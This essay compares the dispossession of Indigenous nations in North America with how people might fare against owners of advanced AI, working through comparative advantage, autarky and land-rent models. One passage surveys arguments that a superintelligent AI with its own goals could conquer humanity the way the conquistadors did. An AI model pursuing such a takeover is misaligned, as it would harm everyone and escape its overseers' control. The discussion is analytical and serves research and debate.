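# Differences between settler dispossession and humans facing owners of advanced AI

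## The settler history and the argument drawn from it

Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes cite the dispossession of Indigenous nations in North America when they ask how people would fare alongside machines that out-produce them. Dispossession means the loss of land or other property through force, coerced sale or changes in law. European settlers and Indigenous nations traded for generations, often to the profit of both, but the Indigenous nations still lost most of their land. Some writers infer that people who own little or no advanced AI could trade profitably with its owners and still lose the resources they live on.

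The argument challenges a reassuring claim about autarky, the state of a group that produces and trades only among its own members. The claim is that if AI drives down the price of everything ordinary people sell, they could stop trading with its owners and go on farming, building and teaching for one another as before. On this view, a group that can refuse trade and keeps its resources cannot end up worse off than it would be on its own. This is the autarky guarantee, and the economist Pascual Restrepo has proved a formal version of it.

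The theory of comparative advantage adds that people could gain from trading with AIs. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does, even if it is worse at making everything. David Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies it to work alongside AI. A short post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives a numerical example. A person spends 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, though the AI is at least 500 times more efficient at either task. According to the post, some people have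 taken this as a reason to trust powerful AIs.

### From trade to reservations

Trade began around the cod fisheries off Newfoundland, where European crews exchanged knives, other iron goods and cloth for pelts. Beaver hats came into fashion in Europe in the late sixteenth century, firms formed that dealt only in furs, and in 1670 the English crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company. Further south, in the Appalachians, the trade was mostly in deerskins.

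Trade and alliance went together. France and Britain competed for Indigenous partners, who used the rivalry to get better prices and military support. In 1763 France gave up its claims in Canada and beyond the Alleghenies, and many nations that had bargained with two empires now faced one. A royal proclamation that year allowed only the Crown to buy Indigenous land. The United States later adopted the same rule for itself, so Indigenous nations ceded land mostly through treaties between governments, on terms that grew worse for them during the nineteenth century. Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the federal government pushed eastern nations across the Mississippi. Reservations followed. They were small tracts, often far from home, and Congress later opened many of them to division and sale under the Dawes Act of 1887.

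These stages overlapped and came at different times in different places. The fur trade around Hudson Bay ran for two centuries before the new Canadian state began signing treaties with northern nations after 1867.

Scholars long had case studies of the land loss and a few rough totals, such as the much-cited 90 million acres lost under the Dawes Act. Farrell, Burow and colleagues published the fullest measurement in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021). They compared each tribe's earliest documented territory within what is now the contiguous United States, often the land it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century, with the land that federal or state government recognises as the tribe's today. Their sources included cession treaties from 1722 to 1883, records of land disputes before the Indian Claims Commission, and tribes' own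 archives. They checked the result against maps from Native Land Digital, an Indigenous-led organisation.

Tribes had a documented presence on about 7.01 million square kilometres in the historical period and have a recognised presence on about 427,000 now, a fall of 93.9 percent if each area is counted once. Many territories overlapped, so Farrell and colleagues also counted each area once for every tribe that used it, which gives a fall of 98.9 percent. Of the tribes in the data, 42.1 percent have no recognised land. The rest hold on average 2.6 percent of their former area, with a median of 0.4 percent, and no tribe has as much land as it once had. Their present land also gets about 23 percent less rain than the land they lost and is less likely to lie over oil and gas.

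Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's past land if the tribe had any territory in it, but used much smaller census areas for the present. This overstates the loss for a tribe that held one valley in a large county. It has little effect on the 93.9 percent figure, because Indigenous nations together held practically the whole country. Two other errors understate the loss. Gaps in the record probably hide some earlier territory, and the present-day figure includes statistical areas in Oklahoma where tribes own only part of the land. The loss is still near-total after allowing for these errors, but a comparison of two dates cannot separate land that armies seized from land that nations sold, freely or under threat, or lost through legislation.

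### Who stands for whom

In the comparison, settlers and the governments behind them stand for the owners of advanced AI, meaning the people, firms or states that own the computers and models able to do most work. Indigenous nations stand for everyone else. Land stands for whatever the rest of humanity would have to keep to live independently of the owners, including actual land. The strongest versions of the comparison assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work, because the owners would then need nobody else's labour.

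Much of the literature compares the AI itself, rather than its owners, to the settlers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), a long catalogue of historical analogies, compares a superintelligent AI with the British in Australia and with Cortés and Pizarro. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier made the comparison with the conquistadors. In these analogies, the AI has its own goals, and all of humanity, including the owners, is the weaker side. The evidence for that scenario is about what training puts into an AI and whether anyone can control it. Even if it showed that an AI would be indifferent to human life, it wouldn't show that a shareholder or a minister would be. That would take evidence about how people behave when they have money, neighbours, rivals and a government over them.

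Some cases in the catalogue fit the human version of the argument better than the AI version the author intended. The East India Company began as a chartered trading firm and ended up with an army, a tax system and courts across large parts of India. The author offers it as a template for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or logistics. But investors owned the Company and people ran it, so it more closely resembles a firm that owns powerful AI than the AI itself.

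One part of the reasoning does carry over between the two scenarios, which is the question of whether the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. The sources on AIs acting for themselves are useful here mainly for that question.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the owners of advanced AI, the argument from the settler history runs as follows.

1. Trade between settlers and Indigenous nations made both sides better off for generations.
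2. The stronger side nevertheless came to gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.
3. Nothing reliably stopped it from taking the land.
4. The second and third premises may also come to hold between the owners of advanced AI and everyone else.
5. So gains from trade do not by themselves protect people from dispossession.

The Hudson's Bay Company's account books provide good evidence for the first premise. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis, who have worked through them, describe the exchange as voluntary. Indigenous hunters trapped the animals, carried the pelts to the posts and bought what they wanted. At York Factory, the Company's largest post, they spent 44 percent of their income in 1740 on producer goods such as guns, shot, knives and twine. Household goods, mainly kettles and blankets, took 9 percent, tobacco and alcohol 24 percent, and cloth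 and other luxuries the rest. They bought no more alcohol than would provide ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region. When a French trader arrived near Fort Albany in 1732, the index of prices the Company paid for furs there rose from about 70 to 81, and Indigenous traders went on playing the French and English off against each other. As prices rose, they brought in more furs and spent a growing share of their income on luxuries.

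They did not depend on the Company for survival, either. Carlos and Lewis put hunting, gathering and other traditional work at 75 to 80 percent or more of Indigenous labour in those decades, so these nations were nearly self-sufficient and could fall back on that work. But higher prices led hunters to take too many beaver, and the yearly catch at Fort Albany dropped from roughly 19,000 skins in the first two decades of the century to 3,600 in 1770. The account books also cover the far north, where few settlers wanted to farm, while Farrell and colleagues measured losses in the United States. The clearest evidence of mutual gain therefore comes from a region where the motive in the second premise was weak.

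People disagree about how much settlers and Native Americans traded overall. One critic of the comparative advantage argument wrote online that settlers "didn't trade much" with Native Americans, and compared the case to our dealings with ants. A reader called this badly wrong. Settlers and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins in large amounts across the continent, Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency, and settlers bought large tracts of land outright. The critic answered that the trade was still small compared with the theft. The reader has the stronger case on the extent of trade. The critic may well be right that the theft was larger by value, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure, and land purchases are hard to classify because they ranged from free sales to robbery under a signed agreement.

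The point also helped the critic less than it seemed to. If the two sides had hardly traded, the history would be weak evidence about whether trade protects the weaker party. The argument from history is strongest if the two sides traded heavily and the weaker party still lost its land.

### Land, labour and Ricardo's law

The second premise became common in the AI debate because of a remark in a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has room for everyone. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a 170-billion-dollar fortune is 77 dollars, and Yudkowsky argues that a billionaire does not give a stranger 77 dollars merely because the sum is small. He adds that humanity could not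 count on buying the sunlight, because it would have to offer something the AI could not get for less elsewhere. In his view, Ricardo's law does not solve this problem. It also never implied that Europeans would gain most by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans in possession of the continent, since the land could be worth more to Europeans than the work of the people on it.

Yudkowsky's own trade example counts only labour, leaving out land and the option of taking it. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. Now suppose the more productive country could save five hours a year by farming its neighbour's fields, compared with the one hour it saves by trading. The theorem would still hold, but the neighbour would be at risk because the more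 productive country would gain more by taking its land than by trading with it.

In general, write *T* for what the stronger side gains from trade, *L* for the value of the land to it, *C* for the cost of seizing and holding the land, and *P* for the penalty it can expect from courts, voters or rival powers. If taking the land ends the trade, seizure pays when

*L* − *C* − *P* > *T*.

If the stronger side can take the land and still trade with the survivors, or force them to work, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The theorem of comparative advantage guarantees only that *T* is not negative. It does not bound *L* or set a minimum for *C* and *P*.

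*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply published within days, accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but corrects the reasoning. Ricardo's model does imply that Europe could grow richer by trading and leaving the land alone than by having no contact at all. Taking the land might have made it richer still. The model compares trade with self-sufficiency, which makes sense only if both parties own themselves and can choose to be left alone. The post imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal and makes everyone there produce wine or cloth. The dictator would still divide the labour efficiently, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on the dictator's wishes, because their alternative would now be death.

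This is the better diagnosis. It traces the failure to a condition of the theorem, the freedom to be left alone with what one has. The autarky guarantee explicitly includes the same condition, that the group must keep its resources. Indigenous nations did not keep theirs, so the settler history is not a counterexample to the guarantee. It is evidence against assuming that the condition will hold merely because both sides profit from trade.

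Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that horses did not vanish when cars came. By the reader's figures, the American herd fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to more than 6 million, and Native American numbers also rebounded after a catastrophic fall. The author thought the exact numbers did not matter, and for land they do not, since Farrell and colleagues' present-day figures come after that rebound and the land did not return with the people. The second objection was that comparative advantage depends on what the AI would give up by doing a task itself, so its being better at every task does not settle the question. That is a correct reading of the theorem. But a reply in the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* noted that an AI that can copy itself gives up little by taking on one more job, and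 that checking slow human work could take more resources than the work is worth, so *T*, as used above, could become very small.

The stronger side in North America consisted of groups with different interests, though the two-country model treats it as a single party weighing *L* against *T*. The Hudson's Bay Company depended on Indigenous hunters for furs and had good reason to leave them where they were. Farmers, land speculators and railway builders gained nothing from furs and a great deal from land. Once they controlled the government, the traders' interest in peace counted for little, and one group's large *T* did not restrain another group with a large *L*. The same could happen among owners of AI if the firms that sell to the public are different from those that want its land or electricity.

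The third premise must be stated carefully because restraints did exist on paper. The Crown claimed the sole right to buy Indigenous land, and the early United States made treaties with Indigenous nations as sovereigns. Courts, Congress, presidents and the army then changed the rules or ignored them. Defenders of the guarantee answer that stronger rules would bind owners of AI and everyone else. Guive Assadi's reply relies on a common property system, in which the same laws and courts protect the property of strong and weak alike.

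### How strong a conclusion

Some conclusions that writers draw from the settler history are much stronger than others. The weakest is that dispossession can happen despite trade, which a single clear case, such as North America, is enough to show. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* relies only on this weakest one when it argues that the chance to trade with a superintelligence is no reason to think its existence is fine.

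A stronger conclusion is that dispossession is likely in the AI case. This requires that the causes that operated in North America be present again, or that something take their place. An even stronger view is that dispossession will happen unless somebody deliberately prevents it. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind about superintelligences that do not care about people, which he says will not spare the sunlight. He bases it mostly on claims about how such minds work, and uses the Native American remark as an illustration. The same conclusion about human owners would need different support, because those claims are not about human minds.

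The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) supports this ordering. Its common-sense guidelines include the principle that an analogy is more plausible the weaker its conclusion. It also distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and raising the idea's probability. The settler history easily shows that the danger deserves to be taken seriously. A catalogue such as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cannot raise its probability much, however long the catalogue grows, because it collects cases in which the danger came true and leaves out those in which a stronger party had the chance and held back.

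### A test for differences

A seventeenth-century colony differs from an economy full of AI in countless ways, and listing the differences proves nothing. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good analogy must rest on causal relations in the known case, and that it fails if the known case's essential properties are missing from the new one. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. They abandoned the model after finding that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because the model's explanation depended on conservation.

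Hesse's rule does not specify which features are essential. Paul Bartha argued in 2010 that this depends on the inference. One first spells out how the features of the known case are connected to the outcome, then checks whether the new case is known to lack any feature that the connection relies on. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives an example of why overall resemblance is not enough. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they live on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but it is the worse candidate because cold hinders life.

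The inequality above explains the land loss. Settlers took land because it was worth more to them than the trade they put at risk (the motive), because they could seize and hold it with losses they could bear (the means), and because no court, voter or rival power made them stop (the absence of restraint). A difference between the two cases is relevant only if it removes or weakens one of these. The settlers' arrival by ship, for example, is irrelevant. The citizenship that people often share with the owners of AI is relevant only if citizens' votes and rights raise the penalty for taking. A difference can also make taking more likely. Owners who want less land than settlers did have a weaker motive, but if AI also makes seizure easy, they may still gain by taking it.

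Whether a given difference contributed to dispossession is a factual question, to be answered by comparing cases. If people lost their land in a place where a supposed cause was missing, its absence from the AI case is little reassurance. The difference is more likely to matter if they kept their land without that cause present, though other things about the place may explain the result. The comparison needs cases of both outcomes, because nobody could distinguish the causes from other shared features by studying only conquests.

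## The autarky guarantee and its conditions

Under the autarky guarantee, a group's standard of living does not fall below what the group could reach alone with its own labour, skills, land and tools. This holds however productive outsiders are, provided the group keeps these resources and is free to refuse any deal, because it will then accept only trades that leave it at least as well off.

Economists had this result for countries long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Gains from International Trade* (1939), Paul Samuelson argued that nobody can rigorously show that free trade is better for a country than every other kind of trade, but that some trade is better than none. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013) give a modern proof for a country consisting of a single household. In isolation, the household consumes exactly what it produces, so at any set of prices, its consumption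 costs as much as its output would sell for. Once it can trade, it can keep producing the same output or switch to output that sells for more. Either way, it can afford what it consumed before, so if it chooses something else, it must like that at least as much. According to the slides, the proof compares trade only with autarky and doesn't show how one trading situation compares with another.

The guarantee is only that people will be no worse off than in isolation, though they may take it to mean no worse off than they are now. Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) gives an example in which the United States has a real income of 0.5 per head in isolation, and trade with China doubles this to 1.0. Chinese workers then become sixteen times as productive at making the good that the United States used to export. Each country now gives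 up the same amount of one good to make the other, so neither has a comparative advantage. Trade stops, and American income falls back to 0.5 and stays there. Americans lose half their income, but the guarantee still holds because they are no worse off than in isolation. Similarly, if the fallback is only what a person could produce alone, someone who lives by selling to other people today could lose every customer to AI without violating the guarantee.

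### Restrepo's proof

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets the floor higher, at what the whole workforce earned before AGI, when workers traded with one another. In the model, people or computers carry out many tasks. With AGI, computers can do every task with a finite amount of compute, or computing power. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Doubling both the number of workers and the amount of compute doubles output, a property economists call constant returns to scale. Markets are competitive, so firms pay for each worker and each unit of compute what it adds to output.

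Some consequences sound bad for workers. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with compute, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity is about 10²¹ operations per second and could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. If each human brain performs 10¹⁸, the top of the chapter's range, eight billion brains would amount to less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that long-run capacity.

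But a tiny share of an enormous income can still be more than people earned before. Restrepo proves in Proposition 6 that total wages in the AGI economy are never lower than they were before AI.

1. Pick a small fraction *n* of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, and send it to a zone without AGI.
2. There the group works as everyone worked before. Because of constant returns, a fraction *n* of the workforce makes a fraction *n* of the old output. The old economy in the model had no compute, so all its output went to wages, which totalled *W*₀. The zone therefore produces *n* × *W*₀.
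3. The rest of the economy loses the group's work. Firms were paying these people exactly what they added to output, so the loss is *n* × *W*ₜ, where *W*ₜ is total wages in the AGI economy.
4. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its workers and compute, so the move cannot raise total output. The gain, *n* × *W*₀, is therefore no larger than the loss, *n* × *W*ₜ.
5. Dividing both by *n* leaves *W*ₜ ≥ *W*₀.

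Suppose 1,000 workers earned a total of 1,000 before AI, and ten of them, suitably chosen, could produce 10 in the zone. If the AGI economy paid those ten a total of only 8, someone could profit by setting up the zone and hiring them at a cost of 8 to produce 10. Competition for workers would push wages up until the profit was gone. The argument works even if nobody moves, as long as the zone is possible.

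Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, had reached a similar result through accounting. Under constant returns and perfect competition, payments to all inputs add up to total output, so wages equal output minus payments for materials and capital. If the interest rate does not change and machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, better technology raises output without raising the return on each unit of capital, so average wages rise.

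Restrepo's baseline is an economy without any compute, which has not existed for decades. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published response to the chapter, object that workers will start from today's partial automation, and that moving from there to full automation may not benefit them. In Restrepo's own account of the transition, total wages can jump down as well as up if compute is plentiful and each advance in software takes over another task at once. Wages could therefore fall well below this year's level and still satisfy Proposition 6.

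### Workers as a group

Proposition 6 is about total wages, which can rise even while many workers lose. For example, an economy might need cooks and drivers, with output equal to twice the square root of the product of their numbers. Fifty of each produce 100, and everyone earns 1. Then an AI that can drive but cannot yet cook does the work of 400 drivers, and output rises to 300. Cooks are now the scarce input and earn 3 each, while drivers earn a third. Total human wages rise from 100 to about 167, even though the human drivers, who are half the workforce, lose two thirds of their pay.

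The drivers cannot restore their wage by leaving on their own, because the economy also needs cooks and drivers alone produce nothing. A zone with both would pay everyone 1 again, but the cooks earn 3 outside it and have no reason to join. This is why the group in step 1 must have the same mix of skills as the whole workforce. The cooks are not safe for long either. In Restrepo's model, when AI takes over the last task that people with a given skill can do, their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute that would replace them.

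In trade theory, too, a group can gain while some of its members lose. Class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013) describe a household that owns a stock of some metal and loses income when its country opens trade with another where that metal is abundant. Samuelson warned that trade cannot be expected to "better each and every individual" (quoted in slides from Vanderbilt University, 2018). Caselli and Manning find that at least one type of worker must gain from new technology, though most workers may lose. If workers could switch occupations freely, all of them would gain, because drivers, for example, would retrain as cooks until both jobs paid the same.

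A government could also compensate the losers. Dixit and Norman, in *The Gains From Free Trade*, showed that taxes on what consumers buy are enough to make free trade better for everyone, under the same conditions that make it better in the one-household case. The government would not need payments tailored to each person, which economists had long assumed were necessary and which no government has the information to make. Compensation is therefore feasible, but neither Proposition 6 nor the older trade theorems address whether the winners would vote for it.

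### Adding land

Restrepo states that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs something else in limited supply, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for it, and "the logic breaks down". Land is the obvious example of such a fixed input, since people cannot readily expand its supply. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds in a footnote that even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise, so AGI could not make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

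The footnote follows from the same proof. If the group moves to the zone with its proportional share of the land as well as its skills, it can again produce its share of the old output, and its departure costs the rest of the economy its wages plus the rent on its land. The sum of wages and rent therefore cannot fall below the old output. But the proof establishes this only for the sum. It is a further assumption that people will collect the rent, and this assumption failed for Indigenous nations.

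Suppose a small economy's output is the square root of labour times land. With 100 human workers and 100 acres, output is 100. Under competition, half of output goes to labour and half to land, so wages and rent are 50 each. Adding AI that does the work of 300 people raises total labour to 400 and output to √(400 × 100) = 200. Rent rises to 100, and labour gets the other 100. Humans now supply a quarter of the labour, so their wages fall to 25, while the owners of the AI get 75.

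How the humans fare depends on the land:

- If they own all of it, they receive 25 in wages and 100 in rent. Their income is 125, up from 100.
- If they never owned any and lived on wages alone, they get 25 in place of 50.
- If they owned it and somebody took it, they get 25 in place of 100.

Technology, output and wages are the same in all three cases.

The guarantee nevertheless holds in each of them. Suppose the humans have *k* acres. Alone, they would produce √(100 × *k*), or 10√*k*. In the wider economy they get 25 + *k*, because they earn 25 from working and an acre now rents for 1. This exceeds what they would produce alone by (√*k* − 5)², which is never negative, so dealing with the owners of the AI is always at least as good as refusing. They get 125 rather than 100 if they have all 100 acres, and 25 rather than nothing if they have no land. Theft lowers the guaranteed minimum to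 what the victims could produce with whatever the thief left them.

The example also shows how much land the humans would have to keep in order to stay at their old income of 100. Wages bring in 25, so rent must supply 75 out of a total of 100, and they need 75 percent of the land. More generally, let total labour be *m* times human labour. Human wages are then 50/√*m* and total rent is 50√*m*. The break-even share *s* solves

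50/√*m* + *s* × 50√*m* = 100,

which gives *s* = 2/√*m* − 1/*m*.

| AI, in human workers | Output | Human wages | AI income | Rent | Share of land humans need for an income of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 2,400 | 500 | 10 | 240 | 250 | 36% |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 5 | 495 | 500 | 19% |

The last column is reassuring for a group that keeps some of its land, since with AI equal to 9,900 workers, the humans could lose four fifths of it and be no poorer than before. The rent column is much less reassuring, because the rent is also what someone else could gain by taking the land. Owners of 300 AI workers who seized all of it would raise their income from 75 to 175, and owners of 9,900 would raise theirs from 495 to 995.

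The owners' need for human labour would hardly deter them from seizing the land. If the humans stopped working in protest, the owners' income would be about 173 instead of 175 in the smaller case, and they would lose roughly a hundredth of a unit in the larger one. In the inequality from the settler history, the value of the land rises with the amount of AI, while the owners' loss from driving the humans out of work shrinks almost to nothing. Only the cost of seizing the land and the expected penalty would still deter them, and nothing in the example makes either grow.

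The square-root formula exaggerates how fast wages fall, because it sets land's share of income at half. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, points out that natural resources earn a fairly small share of income today and considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near present conditions. If land took 5 percent instead of half, human wages would fall by about 7 percent with 300 AI workers and about 21 percent with 9,900. But an economy with a hundred times as much labour is far from present conditions, and land's share could rise if production came to depend on it more heavily. Matthew Barnett's forecast that wages may end up below subsistence relies on a crowding effect of this kind.

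Restrepo's point about expanding supply also holds in the example. If AI added 300 workers but also made every acre four times as productive, human wages would return to 50. According to Thompson and colleagues, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour for Restrepo's results to hold.

### What has to hold

To reassure most people, the guarantee needs four conditions.

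1. Freedom to refuse: the group can turn down any deal, and outsiders then leave it alone.
2. Kept resources: the group still has the land, tools and other inputs it had before.
3. A workable fallback: the group could live tolerably on those resources without the outsiders.
4. Wide enough ownership: most members own some of the resources that gain value, or share in the income from them.

The autarky guarantee holds if a group is free to refuse trade and keeps its resources. But a group with no workable way to live without trade is guaranteed very little, and if a few members own nearly everything, the guarantee means little to the rest.

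It is harder for a group to refuse the AI owners' offers than for one person to do so. In the example, an acre earns 0.5 when only humans farm it and 1 once the AI arrives. A landowner inside a no-AI zone could therefore double the rent by leasing to the AI's owners, and if enough landowners did so, the zone would run out of land without anybody using force. Landless members could not stop a neighbour from leasing out a field, even if they refused every offer they received themselves. To last, the zone would have to hold its land in common or restrict leases to outsiders.

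The resources a group must keep include its tools. Trammell describes an economy in which capital can either assist workers or produce on its own, and in which wages fall towards zero as the second use becomes more productive. Suppose 100 workers with 100 machines make 100, by the same square-root formula, and earn 50. Then any machine can be turned into a robot that makes 2 by itself. The machines' owners convert them until a machine left with the workers also adds 2, which happens when only about six remain. Wages drop to 12.5, although land plays no part and doubling the workers and machines would still double output. Workers who owned all the machines would receive 212.5. A commenter in the discussion *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes "decreasing returns to scale"* noted that labour in Trammell's economy would do far better if it walled itself off. That is true only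 if labour keeps the machines, and the commenter concedes that the example rules this out by letting capital leave.

A group that keeps all its land may still lose from trade if defending the land costs more than the trade brings in. *Trade and insecure resources* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2015) models states that arm themselves to dispute land, oil or water. Depending on world prices, free trade can increase arming so much that its cost exceeds the gains from trade, leaving one or all of the states worse off than in autarky. They may trade anyway, because free trade is always an equilibrium in the model, meaning that no state gains by abandoning it alone. In related work, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that openness to trade intensifies conflict for countries whose exports rely on the contested resource. People who lived by leasing land to the owners of advanced AI would be in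 a similar position, since the trade that raised their income would also raise the value of the land others might want to take. The textbook proof omits the cost of arming because it assumes each side's resources are secure.

Whether a fallback is workable depends partly on the size of the group. Under constant returns to scale, a thousand people could reproduce a small version of the old economy with the same output per head. But real production often needs a much larger population. A thousand people could feed themselves but could hardly make their own antibiotics or computer chips, so a fallback that looks adequate for a country may be a poor one for a village. A group may also gradually lose its fallback as its members stop practising the skills it requires. The Indigenous hunters who supplied the Hudson's Bay Company still had a workable fallback in the early eighteenth century.

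The fallback also sets a floor on wages. In one market simulated in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen humans keep their jobs when AI firms enter, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. People in that market stay in work only while the wage covers what they could get elsewhere. Those with worse alternatives will accept deeper cuts, so full employment doesn't show that workers have avoided a loss. The break-even shares of land have a similar weakness. Humans who hold 19 acres alongside 9,900 AI workers keep their old income of 100, but they now depend on tenants who own the AI, because alone on those acres they would produce only about 44.

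The guarantee can hold for humans as a whole even when ownership is so narrow that nearly all of them end up worse off. Suppose ten of the 100 workers own ten acres each and the other ninety own nothing. When the AI equal to 300 workers arrives, total human income rises from 100 to 125, as the footnote implies. Each landowner's income rises from 5.5 to 10.25, while the income of each landless worker falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The landowners' combined gain is more than twice the landless workers' combined loss, so the landowners could compensate them in full and still be richer than before.

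With 300 AI workers, anyone who owns at least half an acre, half the average holding, ends up no worse off than before. With 9,900, the threshold is a tenth of an acre. A modest stake for everyone would therefore do much to protect people from losses, and shares in the AI itself or a claim on tax revenue would serve as well as land. Any such stake depends on a government that enforces it. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI firms' shareholders could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, and that firms might then stop paying workers what they add to output, contrary to the assumption in Restrepo's proof.

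## Epidemic population collapse

Most of the Indigenous people of the Americas died within about a century of Columbus's first voyage. Owners of advanced AI would face billions of living people, and nothing about the technology requires most of those people to die first. If Indigenous nations lost their land because so many of their people had died, this is a large and relevant difference.

### How many people died

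Nobody counted the population of the Americas before the epidemics, which often travelled ahead of European explorers. Scholars estimate it from tribute lists, baptisms, the reported sizes of armies, the remains of houses and the first colonial censuses. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) collects 119 such estimates for seven regions and totals every possible combination of one estimate per region. Its central figure is 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. It estimates that the population fell by 90 percent over the next century, to about 6 million.

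Koch and colleagues gave every published figure equal weight, so their range reflects how much scholars disagree. It probably understates that disagreement, because scholars who estimate high in one region tend to do so in others, and combining regional estimates independently lets high and low ones cancel out. Other well-known totals run from about 40 million to the 112 million proposed by the anthropologist Henry Dobyns. The proportion lost varies less. If 6 million people survived, the loss was 85 percent on the lower total and 95 percent on the higher.

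DNA gives a rough check on the scale of population collapse in central and southern Mexico. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* uses samples from 33 people to estimate effective population size, the number of breeding adults that would account for the genetic variety found today. It fell from a peak of about 94,000 to below 10,000 around 375 to 400 years ago, and to 4,800 some two centuries ago. The sample is small, the margins of error are wide, and marriage patterns also affect the measure, so it supports a severe collapse but not a precise percentage.

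### Disease alone, or disease with conquest

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby defined a virgin soil epidemic as one that strikes people with no previous contact with the disease, who are therefore almost defenceless against it. Later writers often shortened this to the claim that Native Americans had no immunity. Jones (2003) argues in *Virgin Soils Revisited* that the phrase conflates several different claims.

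One explanation for the collapse is that Europeans had evolved an inherited resistance. Jones doubts this because smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for natural selection. Amazonian peoples with little earlier exposure also produce normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines. Another explanation is that Native Americans had not caught the new diseases as children. This was true of smallpox and measles, and the lack of childhood exposure was dangerous for anyone. When smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 36 percent of the population in a year.

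Hunger, overwork, flight and war also make infections deadlier, and Jones thinks they explain much of the variation in mortality between places. The Peruvian coast lost about 98 percent of its people and the highlands about 71 percent, but Peru's Huamanga region lost only 20 percent between 1532 and 1570. The Navajo grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived, while 80 percent of the English colonists at Jamestown died between 1607 and 1625, amid malnutrition and despair. Jones concludes that contact made heavy mortality likely but not inevitable, and that nobody can now work out how much inherited vulnerability contributed.

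Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund (2015), in *Beyond Germs*, collected essays that put more of the blame on colonisers. Kelton argues in his essay that war and violence did more than smallpox to depopulate the Cherokee. Decker (2017), a geographer who reviewed the book, found much of it persuasive but wished that its contributors had included demographers and experts on infectious disease. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* still describes the older view, innate susceptibility, as the most widely accepted explanation. The 90 percent figure does not distinguish between these explanations, since it covers everyone missing a century later, whatever the cause of death.

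Jones's most telling evidence on land is a comparison by the anthropologist Stephen Kunitz. Hawaiians suffered more severely than Samoans, and Kunitz traces the difference to the way Europeans seized land in each place. Dispossession was therefore sometimes a cause of the deaths as well as a result of them, so the collapse was not simply a natural disaster that came first and left the land open.

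### How a collapse could cost people their land

A nation that had lost most of its members had fewer people to defend its territory. According to American Heritage, Samuel de Champlain found the New England coast too heavily populated for the French to settle. The Pilgrims were worse prepared, but they arrived fifteen years later, after an epidemic, and the survivors let them stay. The archaeologist Robert Kelly makes a similar point about an earlier decline, caused partly by drought and war. His team estimates from radiocarbon dates that North America's population fell by at least 30 percent from a peak before 1150. Kelly told Archaeology's *Making History* that Europeans arriving 300 or 400 years sooner "wouldn't have lasted a day" against a centre such as Cahokia. His claim is speculative, but larger populations clearly raised the cost of seizure, *C* in the earlier inequality.

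Population collapse also made land look unused. Koch and colleagues estimate that farmers abandoned about 56 million hectares, roughly the area of France, and that wild vegetation grew back over it. The Pilgrims built Plymouth on the cleared fields of Patuxet, a village whose people had nearly all died. Land without a visible farmer took less effort to occupy. Settlers could also tell themselves, and later a court, that nobody owned it, which lowered the expected penalty for taking it.

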